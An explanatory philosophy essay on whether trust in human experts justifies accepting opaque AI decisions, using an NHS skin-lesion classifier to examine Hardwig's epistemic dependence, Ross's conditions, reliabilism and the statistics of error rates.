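# Does trust in human experts justify accepting opaque AI decisions?

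## What is the argument from human experts to opaque AI?

People act every day on the judgments of doctors, engineers and scientists whose reasoning they cannot follow. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means holding a belief based on evidence that someone else has and that one may not be able to understand. Machine-learning systems, which learn from large sets of examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, now produce similar judgments, and often nobody can explain in detail how they produced a given output. Some philosophers think that if people without training in a field may reasonably accept an expert's judgment without checking the reasons for it, then perhaps all of us may reasonably accept the judgment of an accurate machine in the same way.

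Suppose a dermatologist examines a dark mole on a patient's shoulder through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens for skin, and tells her it should come off. She doesn't know what he saw that worried him, but she books the removal. Now suppose instead that a nurse photographs the mole, and an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, labels it "melanoma" and recommends removal. The patient can't follow how the program reached this result, and this time neither can the nurse or the engineers who built it. If it was sensible to book the removal on the dermatologist's word, why would it be foolish to book it on the classifier's output?

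English hospitals already do something close to this. NICE, which assesses treatments and devices for the National Health Service (NHS), describes a tool called DERM that analyses photographs of suspicious moles. When DERM labels a lesion as cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case and decides what to do. When it labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway. The software therefore acts alone only on benign results, which are arguably harder to accept because no clinician need look at the photograph. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026), a report from a dermatology congress, says two hospital sites managed 8,391 patients this way, with a consent rate of 86 percent for autonomous decisions. Skin Analytics (2026), the company that makes DERM, says all 18 NHS trusts in South East England will use it from this autumn. Dermatologists have been warier. The Independent's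 *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS* reported in 2025 that their British association wanted every patient to have some input from a dermatologist until there was more evidence.

### The argument in four lines

Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Laypeople are justified in relying on the judgments of experts whose reasoning they cannot follow.
2. So a person can be justified in relying on a judgment without having reasons that he or she understands.
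3. Some opaque AI systems are at least as reliable as human experts at the same task.
4. So we may accept the decisions of those systems, although nobody can follow how they reach them.

Hardly anyone disputes line 1, which the philosopher John Hardwig defended in an influential 1985 paper. If it were false, almost nobody could reasonably leave home ahead of a hurricane or buy a carbon monoxide alarm. Line 2 follows from it, but establishes only that the patient's own understanding is not necessary. Something else must justify her, because she would not be justified in booking surgery on a stranger's word. If her justification comes from the dermatologist's exams, or from his liability for a mistake, then the classifier needs an equivalent. Most of the dispute is about a premise the argument leaves out, that whatever justifies reliance on experts is also present in the machine's case.

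Line 3 has to be tested by experiment, and for moles the evidence is respectable but limited. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies that collected their cases as patients came through the clinic, with more than 2,500 participants. Dermatologists caught 78.6 percent of the melanomas and correctly cleared 75.3 percent of the other lesions, and the AI systems performed comparably. But only five of the studies reported on AI working alone, and nine had preselected the patients, leaving out many of the harmless spots common in an ordinary clinic. An AI system's reliability also depends on which patients it is used for. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends that a second reader check the AI system DERM's results for patients with black or brown skin. DERM's performance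 in these groups looks similar so far, but they make up fewer of its cases. The claim that an AI is "at least as reliable" can therefore be true for some patients but unproven for others.

Line 4 goes further than the lines above it in two ways. It is about accepting a decision, while lines 1 and 2 are about relying on a judgment. It also involves ignorance that everyone shares, whereas in the earlier case only the patient was ignorant.

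### Trained experts and ordinary reasoners

A related but distinct argument compares AI with human minds, which are generally closed to other people. It holds that a loan officer's brain is no easier to inspect than a neural network, so requiring the network to be transparent applies a double standard. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) makes the underlying point that people are often opaque to one another, and that much of what goes on in our own brains is inaccessible to us even when we know the inputs and outputs.

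In *AI and the expert* (2022), the philosopher Amber Ross thinks that comparing AI with ordinary reasoners is the wrong way to defend opaque AI. When the stakes are high, we may not ask ordinary reasoners for a full record of their thinking, but we do expect an explanation that makes sense to most other people. Someone who turns down a loan application and can say only "I had a feeling" fails to meet that standard. So even if the comparison succeeds, it shows only that AI is on a par with people who owe us an explanation.

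Trained experts are exempt from that test. The patient would need something like the dermatologist's training to fully understand his reasoning, and nobody thinks she should get it before agreeing to treatment. This is a much better precedent for opaque AI, because we knowingly accept a process we do not understand in matters of life and death. It is also more demanding. We grant the exemption to people who have earned it in some way, so anyone who invokes it for a classifier has to say what justifies extending it to a classifier.

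### Three grades of opacity

A process is opaque to a person who does not know or cannot follow its relevant steps. Because opacity depends on the person, the word covers at least three situations, and line 1 of the argument is much more likely to be true in some of them than in others.

The mildest kind of opacity is lay opacity, where only outsiders can't follow the reasoning. Dermatology students learn the ABCD checklist for melanoma: asymmetry, an irregular border, uneven colour, and a diameter generally above six millimetres. If a dermatologist worked from that list, his patient might not follow his reasoning, but any colleague could. Secrecy has much the same effect. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) distinguishes opacity that comes from complexity from opacity that arises only for some users, or only because someone has restricted access to the model. A company that keeps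 its code private makes it opaque to its customers, and could remove that opacity by publishing the code.

A process can also be opaque to the expert who carries it out. The checklist poorly describes what good dermatologists do. *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity* summarises research suggesting that explicit rules do not work very well and that skill at classifying lesions depends more on "non-analytical pattern recognition". On that account, a dermatologist recognises a melanoma roughly as he recognises a face. He may correctly point out a ragged border afterwards, even if the border was not what led him to the diagnosis.

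The most opaque processes have steps that nobody can know in full. The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2008) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if and only if "the nature of X" makes it impossible for X to know them all.

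The patient's relation to a dermatologist who follows a checklist fits the weaker definition, because she does not know his steps but might learn them with enough years of study. Humphreys thought a large simulation fits the stronger one for every human being, because its computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. He did not take this as a reason to give up on simulations, and wrote that science now has "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities". He saw a parallel with large scientific collaborations, where no single member understands the whole, but he held that the sources of the opacity are very different, which is awkward for the argument from experts. Somebody in a collaboration understands each part, whereas nobody examines most of the steps in a simulation.

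One weakness of the definition is the word "impossible". Durán and Formanek point out in *Grounds for trust* (2019) that if it means logically impossible, hardly anything would count as opaque, since a person could survey every step without contradiction. In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), Zednik takes it to mean impossible in practice, given limited time, money and computing power, so he expects better analytic tools to reduce opacity. If he is right, a classifier that is opaque to everyone today may not always be.

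Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects to defining opacity in terms of "epistemically relevant elements". If a process is described as a few large steps, a scientist can know the elements. If it is described as millions of separate additions, nobody can know them all, but then it is doubtful that each addition is relevant to anything. The objection is strong for the mole classifier, because the patient's doctor wants to know what in the picture led to the result, not to see a list of multiplications. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

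The classifier may still be very opaque. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Humphreys came to describe the opacity of deep neural networks as "representational". In a 2017 paper, he and Ramón Alvarado suggested that some machine representations have features that match no familiar concept. Another person can check a dermatologist's description of an "irregular border" against the mole, but the feature a network detects may have no name.

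This bears on line 2. If experts are opaque only to outsiders, the precedent shows that the patient need not understand, provided that somebody does. If experts are often opaque to themselves as well, the precedent is stronger, because we would already be accepting judgments whose actual basis no one can state. The research suggests that dermatologists' judgments are opaque in this second way, which would strengthen the case for opaque AI.

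### Ross's blueprint

Ross gives the fullest statement of the argument. She says we want transparency mostly as a stand-in for trustworthiness, since seeing inside a system would help us decide whether to trust it. Patients can decide whether to trust doctors without seeing inside their reasoning, because they know that institutions verify medical training and that a person without the skill would not normally hold the post. If something similar could establish that an AI system is trustworthy, its opacity would matter less. Ross is arguing against the philosopher Scott Robbins, who would keep opaque AI out of morally sensitive areas such as sentencing and medical diagnosis. She replies that we already allow opaque processes in those areas when we rely on experts.

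She then takes Hardwig's account of when a layperson may defer, condenses it to three conditions, and adapts each to AI.

| When a layperson may defer to an expert | When we may use opaque AI |
|---|---|
| The layperson has not done the reasoning. | Neither humans nor transparent models have done the task on the scale intended for the opaque model. |
| The layperson is not capable of doing it. | Transparent models are not practically capable of the task. |
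| The layperson cannot assess the evidence or see how it supports the expert's decision. | We cannot satisfactorily explain the model in a reasonable time, given how urgent the task is. |

The left column describes the limits of one person, while the right column describes limits that everyone shares. In the left column, there is still an expert who has done the inquiry and sees how the evidence supports the conclusion. Meeting Ross's conditions shows that we have no better-understood option, which is a good reason to consider the opaque one, but it doesn't show that the opaque one is any good. Ross recognizes this and says that the model must also be reliable and trustworthy. She proposes to establish this through certification and agreement among independently built models.

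For a particular use she offers three guiding questions:

- (A) Is the context ethically significant, meaning that it could substantially affect someone's welfare? If not, opacity raises no ethical concern.
- (B) Could a transparent process, human or artificial, do the task equally well, counting fairness as well as accuracy and speed?
- (C) Do the benefits of success outweigh both the cost of failing and the cost of not doing the task at all?

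In a significant context, opaque AI may be permissible only if the answer to (B) is no and the answer to (C) is yes.

These tests are stricter than the four-line argument. Ross expects them to rule out many of the notorious uses already under way, though she does not go through them case by case. On a plain reading, they exclude an opaque score for defendants or loan applicants wherever a simple, readable model predicts as well, and an opaque hiring tool that does no more than a personnel department already did. She adds that bias alone may be enough to forbid such hiring tools. The tests also exclude any model that its owner could explain but has not, since the owner must be unable to explain it and not just unwilling to spend the money. How many uses they permit depends heavily on (B). Ross quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wrote in 2019 that she had yet to meet a high-stakes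 application that needed a complete black box. If that were still true, Ross's blueprint would permit almost no high-stakes uses.

In the mole case, the context is plainly significant, but it is less clear whether the dermatologist counts as a "transparent process". If he does, and the classifier only matches him, then (B) counts against the classifier. If he does not, and Ross does call expert reasoning a genuine black box to most of society, then (B) cannot favour him for being transparent, and the choice is between two black boxes. On either reading, the classifier can still pass (B), because Ross insists that doing a task equally well includes doing it fast enough and at the required scale. The case for the classifier here is therefore a shortage of dermatologists, and its supporters do argue from capacity. HealthDay reported a saving of 2,851 clinician hours, a 62 percent gain in capacity.

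Ross also does not go as far as line 4. She wants humans to stay involved to make value judgments in particular cases, to weigh benefits and drawbacks that share no common scale, and to watch for bias. A pathway that discharges a patient without a clinician looking at the case arguably fails that requirement, unless the people who set the threshold for "benign" count as involved.

### Where the comparison may fail

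The step from the dermatologist to the classifier could go wrong at any of these points:

- A record of past accuracy may not carry over to the next patient, or to a different camera.
- Dermatologists may be less opaque than they look, if the reasons they give colleagues are the real ones.
- A medical licence attests to years of broad training, and a device certificate to tests of one product.
- A dermatologist answers for a mistake, and a classifier cannot.
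- Colleagues can retrace a diagnosis, whereas a rival classifier can only return the same label or another one.
- The patient can ask the dermatologist what would change his mind.
- She may know things he does not, and it is unclear whether his verdict should replace her reasons or join them.
- Believing that a mole is probably cancerous is different from agreeing to surgery.
- The law may demand reasons from whoever decides, even where the patient is content without them.

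## How can a layperson be justified in believing an expert they cannot follow?

Ross took her conditions for deferring to an expert from John Hardwig, who wanted to explain how people can rationally hold beliefs they have no evidence for. Hardwig (1985) began *Epistemic Dependence* with his own beliefs that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat was a condition called premature ventricular contraction. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them in one lifetime, because much of it would take years of training to obtain.

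He concluded that such beliefs are usually rational. The argument for opaque AI borrows that conclusion, so it matters how he reached it.

### Hardwig's formula

Suppose A has evidence for a proposition p and B has none. Hardwig counts as evidence anything that helps establish that p is true, including sound arguments as well as facts. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, and Hardwig thinks this can make it rational for B to believe p too. In the mole case, p is "this mole is cancerous", A is the dermatologist and B is the patient. Most of what she knows is about him. She knows that he trained for years and has just examined her shoulder through a dermatoscope, so she has good reason to think he has done whatever inquiry it takes to find out whether p is true.

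Hardwig defines an expert as someone whose inquiry has been "sustained, prolonged, and systematic". He would believe a service station attendant who told him his oil was fine, but he wouldn't call the attendant an expert, because checking oil is too simple to require expertise. His definition deliberately doesn't require experts to be right, since even experts often can't tell which of them is right, but people can usually find out who has done the inquiry. He still thinks experts are less likely than other people to be mistaken about questions that take sustained inquiry to answer, provided such inquiry actually helps to answer them.

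Hardwig thinks the formula holds even when B, like the layperson in Ross's table, has not done the inquiry, could not do it and cannot assess the evidence. He lists being unable to understand A's evidence at all as a separate, fourth limitation. He adds that B might never be able to become competent.

He was in most of these positions himself. He could understand a study of how mass media affect voters, but he didn't know enough about social science methods to judge whether it was good. He was worse off with relativity, because he had struggled through first-year calculus, could not read the physics, and doubted that any amount of effort would change that.

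Hardwig argues that B's belief is rational in such a case because calling it irrational would have absurd consequences. Any complex society has far more relevant evidence than one person could collect. If a belief were rational only when the believer had the evidence, a very large share of everyone's beliefs would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more. This is a good argument that relying on experts must often be rational, but it leaves open which features of experts make it so.

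### Why not think for oneself?

Hardwig calls it a romantic ideal that a responsible person in B's position should study the subject and then decide. He traces this attitude to Kant, who made "think for oneself" one of his rules for avoiding error. Hardwig grants that people can escape their dependence on particular experts by learning a subject properly, but says that if he tried to do this for every subject, his beliefs would be "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational". A patient who reads about moles for a weekend and then overrules her dermatologist has replaced a trained judgment with an untrained one. Hardwig says that even a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the problem and make his own diagnosis.

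She could ask other doctors whether her dermatologist is any good. Hardwig thinks this is sensible, but it only lengthens the formula by adding a third person, C, whose opinion of A becomes part of B's reason for believing p. B then depends on C as well as on A. She can also raise an objection with the dermatologist, but he has to judge whether it is a good one, because she lacks the training. Hardwig allows a few grounds for refusing to defer, such as evidence that the expert is biased or lying.

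Hardwig argues that laypeople should defer to experts because thinking independently leads to worse beliefs. Defenders of opaque AI can use the same argument, since an accurate classifier also gives better results than a patient who has spent a weekend reading about their condition.

### A paper with 99 authors

Experts depend on experts too. Hardwig's main example was a particle physics paper submitted in 1983, which reported measurements of "charmed" particles made at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. William Bugg, one of its 99 authors, told Hardwig that it took about 50 person-years to make the equipment and improve the accelerator, and that some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Afterward the team split into five regional groups, which went through millions of pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved charm.

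Nobody could have done the experiment alone, and many of the 99 authors would not have known where a given number in the paper came from. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to physical theory that the results might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

Does anyone know that the paper's result is true? Hardwig reduced the situation to five people:

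- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows that m, and that if m, then o.
- D knows that B knows that n, that C knows that o, and that if n and o, then p.
- E knows that D knows that p.

If people can only know p by a route like this, nobody has all the evidence for p. D comes closest, but has taken both n and o on trust. Hardwig was not willing to conclude that p isn't knowledge, because then a great deal of modern science wouldn't be knowledge either.

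Hardwig saw two alternatives. Either D and E know p "vicariously", so a person can know something without having the evidence for it and perhaps without fully understanding it, or no individual knows p but the community of all five does. The second keeps the traditional idea that a knower must understand what is known and have the evidence for it, but requires accepting that a group can be a knower. He suspected that many philosophers would find the second easier to accept, but left the choice to his readers.

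Under either option, someone holds each piece of the evidence. A has the evidence for m, and if A had only guessed, C would have nothing to pass on to D and the justification would fail. When an opaque system supplies m, it is hard to say who holds the evidence for it.

### Does the patient have evidence after all?

Hardwig also claimed, more strangely, that B's reasons are good reasons to believe p but are *not* evidence for p. Other philosophers have attacked this claim. The patient's knowledge of her dermatologist's training shows that he knows what he is talking about, which Hardwig thought was different from showing that the mole is cancerous. He pointed out that the case for p is no stronger after B learns of A's evidence than it was before. If a second expert had evidence against p, he argued, only A's evidence would count against it, and B's faith in A would add nothing.

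Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, calls this the "no-evidence thesis" and rejects it. He proposes that if a layperson has good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe p, this is itself evidence, for the layperson, that p is true. He finds Hardwig's arguments for the thesis inconclusive and says that it fits badly with the rest of Hardwig's view. Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, explains the difficulty. Scientists take much of what they believe from other scientists, as the physics paper shows. If an expert's word is never evidence, then a dermatologist who learned something from a colleague has no evidence for it, and a patient who believes the dermatologist has evidence is wrong. The formula would therefore fail in many of the ordinary cases it was meant to explain.

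Hardwig could reply that we should rely only on experts who have done the research themselves. But laypeople can seldom tell whether an expert has, and sometimes the expert obviously hasn't, as in Moretti's example of someone teaching an introductory physics course.

Moretti adds an argument from probability. Let E be the fact that an expert has asserted p, and let K be the proposition that the expert has strong evidence for p. Count something as evidence for p if learning it should raise one's confidence in p, which in symbols means that Pr(p | E) is greater than Pr(p). A theorem due to the philosophers Tomoji Shogenji and William Roche shows that E is evidence for p if three conditions hold:

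- E makes K more likely.
- K makes p more likely.
- E never makes p less likely, either when K is true or when K is false.

For an ordinary scientific claim, all three are plausible. Suppose that before her appointment a patient thinks there is a 5 percent chance that her dermatologist will find strong evidence of melanoma. She puts the probability of melanoma at 80 percent if he does and 2 percent if he doesn't, so her overall confidence that she has it is about 6 percent. He then tells her she has melanoma, and she becomes 90 percent sure that he has found strong evidence. If his words tell her nothing beyond that, her confidence that she has melanoma should rise to about 72 percent, and it would be odd to insist that she has received no evidence.

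Moretti limits the result to natural science and mathematics, because a leading economist who predicts a crash may help to cause one. He concedes that Hardwig's thesis would be true if it were about the evidence available to a whole community, since passing a finding from one member to another adds nothing to the community's evidence. But he thinks the thesis would then be much less interesting, because people who call an expert's testimony "evidence", for example in court, hardly ever mean evidence for the whole community.

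Almassi and Moretti seem to be right about the ordinary meaning of evidence, and this helps defenders of opaque AI a little. If evidence is whatever should raise our confidence, then the output of a usually accurate classifier is evidence, whether or not anybody has reasons for it. It may even be evidence in the community sense, since the result for a mole that no clinician has examined is new information.

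But Hardwig anticipated losing this argument, and said in a footnote that most of his other points would survive as long as readers granted that B's reasons logically depend on A's. The argument from probability does not remove that dependence. The patient's confidence rises because she thinks her dermatologist probably has strong evidence, so the increase in the calculation depends on K. For the classifier, we have to replace K with something else.

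### Where the chain of authority ends

The most important passage for opaque AI is Hardwig's passing remark that a sound chain of appeals to authority "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". Otherwise, everyone in the chain is relying on someone else, and nobody has the evidence.

Suppose an English hospital discharges a patient after the DERM software classifies her mole as benign. She believes the mole is harmless because the hospital told her so, and the hospital believes it because the software classified her photograph as benign. If the hospital had relied on a dermatologist, this chain would end with a person who had seen the mole and had reasons for calling it harmless. When the hospital relies on DERM instead, who or what is at the end of the chain?

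The engineers who developed the software are the natural first guess for whom to trust, because we usually trust the makers of instruments. Few people can explain how their carbon monoxide alarm works, but someone at the manufacturer can. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes the accepted view among philosophers who study trust between scientists. Scientists may use an instrument they do not understand as long as someone does understand it, takes responsibility for it, and can be trusted. On this view, relying on the instrument means relying on its makers.

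Koskinen argues that essentially opaque AI breaks this arrangement, because nobody fully understands how the system works, including the people who built it. She describes an experiment in which Brown and colleagues designed a small, colourful patch that anyone could print and place in a scene. Image classifiers labelled pictures containing the patch "toaster", whatever else was in them. The researchers plausibly suggested that training teaches a classifier to pick out the most conspicuous item in an image, but it is still not entirely clear why the patch works so well.

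Developers know which examples they trained the network on and how they adjusted it. But they have never looked at this patient's mole and could not say what in the photograph led the network to output "benign". In judging whether her mole is harmless, they are laypeople like her. The 99 physicists were in a better position because, although none of them understood the whole experiment, each part had someone who understood it.

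### Could the system itself be the expert?

Perhaps the chain ends with the classifier, since it has processed the photograph and can, in a sense, draw on the results of a vast number of earlier cases. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks some AI systems may qualify as epistemic authorities, particularly if authority depends on being reliable and better placed to detect the truth rather than on having beliefs or intending to communicate them. Machine-learning models can find patterns that no human could reasonably discern, and Lange compares this advantage with the one experts have over laypeople.

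But Hardwig's A must have good reasons to believe p, and a classifier probably doesn't believe anything. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) notes that most philosophers think giving testimony requires an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) sets a higher bar, requiring people who testify to stand behind their words. Bell proposes treating AI systems *as if* they were human testifiers for the purpose of answering particular questions, and reads Ross's argument as an example. This method is reasonable where the relevant similarities hold, but here it assumes too much, because the dispute is over whether a machine can take the place of a person with reasons.

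In *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, Baggio argues that a source can give us knowledge it doesn't have. This contradicts the principle that if you know something solely because someone told you, then that person must know it too. In a well-known counterexample from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a creationist named Stella teaches her pupils evolutionary theory accurately because she thinks it is her duty. The pupils come to know that the theory is true, although Stella doesn't believe it. Baggio thinks a diagnostic AI is in a similar position, and imagines one called HealthBot-X, which suggests a rare neurological disorder that a patient's doctors have missed for five years.

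Stella's case, however, has no bearing on Hardwig's requirement. She is in the middle of a chain of testimony that starts with biologists, who have plenty of evidence for evolution. Baggio himself distinguishes the principle he attacks from a weaker "first-link" principle, which requires only that somebody at the start of the chain has knowledge. This is close to what Hardwig needed, and Stella's case satisfies it. Baggio replies to the charge that Stella is a mere conduit by pointing out that a creationist could have written her textbook too. That is true, but the chain would still start with the biologists, however many creationists came between them and the pupils.

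HealthBot-X is a better test case because it produces a new claim instead of repeating an old one. But in Baggio's story it also recommends an antibody test, and the doctors confirm the diagnosis, so they end up with evidence of their own. A hospital that classifies a mole as benign and then ignores it gets no such confirmation.

Baggio's strongest example is a real one, AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins. He says that scientists could in theory have derived these structures from known physical principles, but in practice the calculations were beyond them. So here, it seems, is knowledge that began with a machine. Zakharova (2025), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, presents the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

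1. AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
2. Predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless someone or something can derive them from established scientific principles.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque to humans.

Zakharova holds that the principles implicit in AlphaFold count as scientific knowledge, even though humans can't read them, if they are properly integrated into the work of the scientific community. She relies on the philosopher Alexander Bird's theory that scientific knowledge is irreducibly social, so a community can know things that no individual knows.

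This sounds like Hardwig's second option, but that option was attractive because the members of his community together had all the evidence and understanding. Zakharova's community lacks both, at least for the principles inside AlphaFold. Someone who chose Hardwig's option to keep the traditional idea of knowledge would have no reason to follow her.

### Has the formula broken, and does it matter?

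Hardwig's formula doesn't apply if the developers lack reasons for the particular verdict and the system isn't the kind of thing that has reasons. The patient then cannot have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, because nothing fills the role of A. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) make a similar point about scientific communities in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They accept that scientists constantly rely on one another's understanding, because some member of the community has that understanding and others can question that member. When no human understands an AI's output, the community has no such member.

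Hardwig's explanation doesn't cover the classifier, but reliabilists think they can explain in another way why it is reasonable to believe what the classifier indicates. According to process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Neither the believer nor anyone else needs to understand the process. Durán and Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations. They hold that scientists can rely on an opaque simulation if they have checked its results by validating it, testing its robustness, looking at its past successes and failures, and consulting experts. The methods of checking must themselves be reliable, so this account also involves a chain, but one made up of checks.

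Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, uses this idea to answer Koskinen. Using AlphaFold2 as his example, he argues that justified trust in a system depends on whether researchers have compellingly established its reliability in a given context, and whether we can trust them to have done so properly. The chain of trust then ends with people again, since those who ran the tests do have evidence. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, likewise argues that a sound inductive basis can justify trusting AI systems that nobody can explain.

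The dermatologist had reasons to believe that the patient's mole was harmless, whereas the testers have reasons to believe that the system is nearly always right when it classifies a mole as harmless. The patient, or the hospital on her behalf, has to infer the first claim from the second. This is an ordinary statistical inference, like the one we make when we take a drug because it worked in a trial. But it is sound only if her mole is sufficiently like the ones in the tests, and in this arrangement it is possible that nobody has looked at her mole to check.

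Whether the reliabilist reply succeeds depends on why expert inquiry matters. If it matters only as a sign that the expert is likely to be right, then direct evidence of accuracy is at least as good, and the patient loses nothing by relying on that evidence instead. Much of what Hardwig says supports this view. He recommends deference because experts make fewer mistakes, and his definition gives no special weight to long inquiry into questions that inquiry cannot help to answer. But he identifies experts by their inquiry because it is so often impossible to check who is right. A defender of opaque AI therefore has to show that the answers can be checked in the case at hand. A laboratory can settle whether a mole was cancerous, but many of the questions we put to experts have no comparable test.

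Some philosophers doubt that reliability is all that matters, even where we can measure it. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that the principles that entitle scientists to rely on deep learning are new and can't be reduced to our reasons for relying on instruments or experts. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* argues that using opaque systems undermines doctors' knowledge in high-stakes cases, even though the systems are often very accurate. Hardwig's position is compatible with this view, because he thought knowing something takes better reasons than rationally believing it. A doctor could then rationally act on a classifier's output without knowing that it was correct.

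Heidari and Mohseni reply to Ortmann that reliability may be enough for knowledge but not for understanding, and that science aims at understanding. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. Most of us would use it, and they think we should, but if it began to make errors, a society that relied on it could not notice or correct them.

This is a serious objection to handing science over to opaque systems, but it has much less force against a patient who wants to know whether to have a mole removed. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one. Heidari and Mohseni accept both practices because clinical trials can show that a treatment works before anybody can say why. They would let doctors use a treatment discovered by AI on the same basis, recorded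 as "verified but not yet understood". If they are right, good testing can justify believing what one cannot follow, as Hardwig's formula can, but someone who defends the classifier by its testing is no longer arguing from the precedent of experts.

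## Is a good track record enough to rely on a system nobody understands?

If testing is what justifies relying on a classifier, drugs may be the better precedent, because doctors prescribe them on the strength of trial results. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used this precedent to defend opaque AI against critics who wanted hospitals to use simpler models that people can understand, even if those models were somewhat less accurate.

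### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London starts with why we expect experts to explain their decisions. A structural engineer can say why a bridge needs a thicker beam because engineers understand loads and materials very well. Her client can use the explanation to question the design. Critics of opaque AI expect the same of medicine, but London thinks doctors often can't give such explanations because they know too little about what causes disease and why treatments work. As with anaesthesia and lithium, doctors used aspirin without understanding it, prescribing it for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked.

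He also argues that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. A patient who asked why she needed the operation would have heard a sensible answer, but clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more people were getting lung cancer and dying in that group than in the control group.

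London concludes that where we know little about causes, careful testing matters more than explanation. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to interpret means missing some diagnoses the better model would have caught. But he doesn't think accuracy alone is enough. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks it has passed tests on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should test it on data from several settings and look for the conditions in which it fails. They should then run trials comparing patient outcomes with those under usual care, and hospitals should keep checking its accuracy afterwards.

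These conditions matter because an aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, but a mole classifier's input depends on the camera, the lighting and which patients the local doctors refer. Its accuracy in one hospital is therefore a weaker guide to its accuracy in the next.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek give the most developed philosophical account of when testing is enough, which they call computational reliabilism after Goldman's process reliabilism. Goldman used the example of an espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, a good cup makes it more likely that the next one will be good, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck. For computers, the principle is that a person is justified in believing a result if the belief comes from a reliable computer simulation.

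Their four sources of evidence that m is reliable work like this:

1. Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
2. Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see which results they share. Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one tracking individual people and the other tracking populations connected by travel, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. They differed by 5 to 10 percent on how many people it would infect.
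3. A history of successful and unsuccessful uses. Programmers keep the techniques that have worked and drop those that have failed.
4. Expert knowledge. Specialists choose the assumptions that go into a model and judge whether its results fall in a believable range.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source on its own, because one expert's judgment can be idiosyncratic. They also ask for more than Goldman, whose theory holds that a person with good eyesight is justified in believing what she sees, even if she has never had an eye test. They think this fails to explain why scientists work so hard to check their methods. Durán and Formanek's account therefore requires a chain of checks, though they admit that they can't say where it ends.

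Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses by a method nobody can follow. They argue that if the four sources show the system is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right, but that this alone doesn't justify giving it. They treat tools that partly reveal how a system works as supplementary evidence of its reliability.

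Computational reliabilism requires much more than a good score on a test. But a defender of opaque AI can't rely too heavily on the fourth source, because the aim was to show that we can accept results no expert can assess. The defense therefore depends mostly on the system's record of right and wrong answers.

### What 300 clean cases can show

Suppose a classifier handles 300 patients and makes no serious errors. If its true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^300. At a rate of 1 percent, that is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent, so at the usual 95 percent confidence level we can rule out rates above about 1 percent. But a classifier that makes a serious error in 1 case out of 200 would still make none in 300 patients about 22 percent of the time, so we can't rule out lower rates like that.

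*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut for this calculation. If nothing has gone wrong in n cases, where n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval is about 3/n. For 300 cases, the limit is 1 percent, so a hospital that used the classifier on 10,000 patients could have as many as 100 serious errors. Bringing the limit down to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a serious error. The cases must also be independent, so 300 photographs of 30 patients would be much weaker evidence. The paper was written for surgeons, who can also underestimate the risk of an operation that has not yet gone badly wrong for them.

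Humphreys thought rare errors were a problem for reliabilism itself. He argued in a 2020 talk that we should stop calling a system reliable if it makes one bad enough mistake, even if the mistake hardly changes its average. He called these mistakes "statistically insignificant but serious" errors. They matter more in medicine than in most sciences, because an accuracy score counts a missed melanoma and an unnecessary biopsy as one error each.

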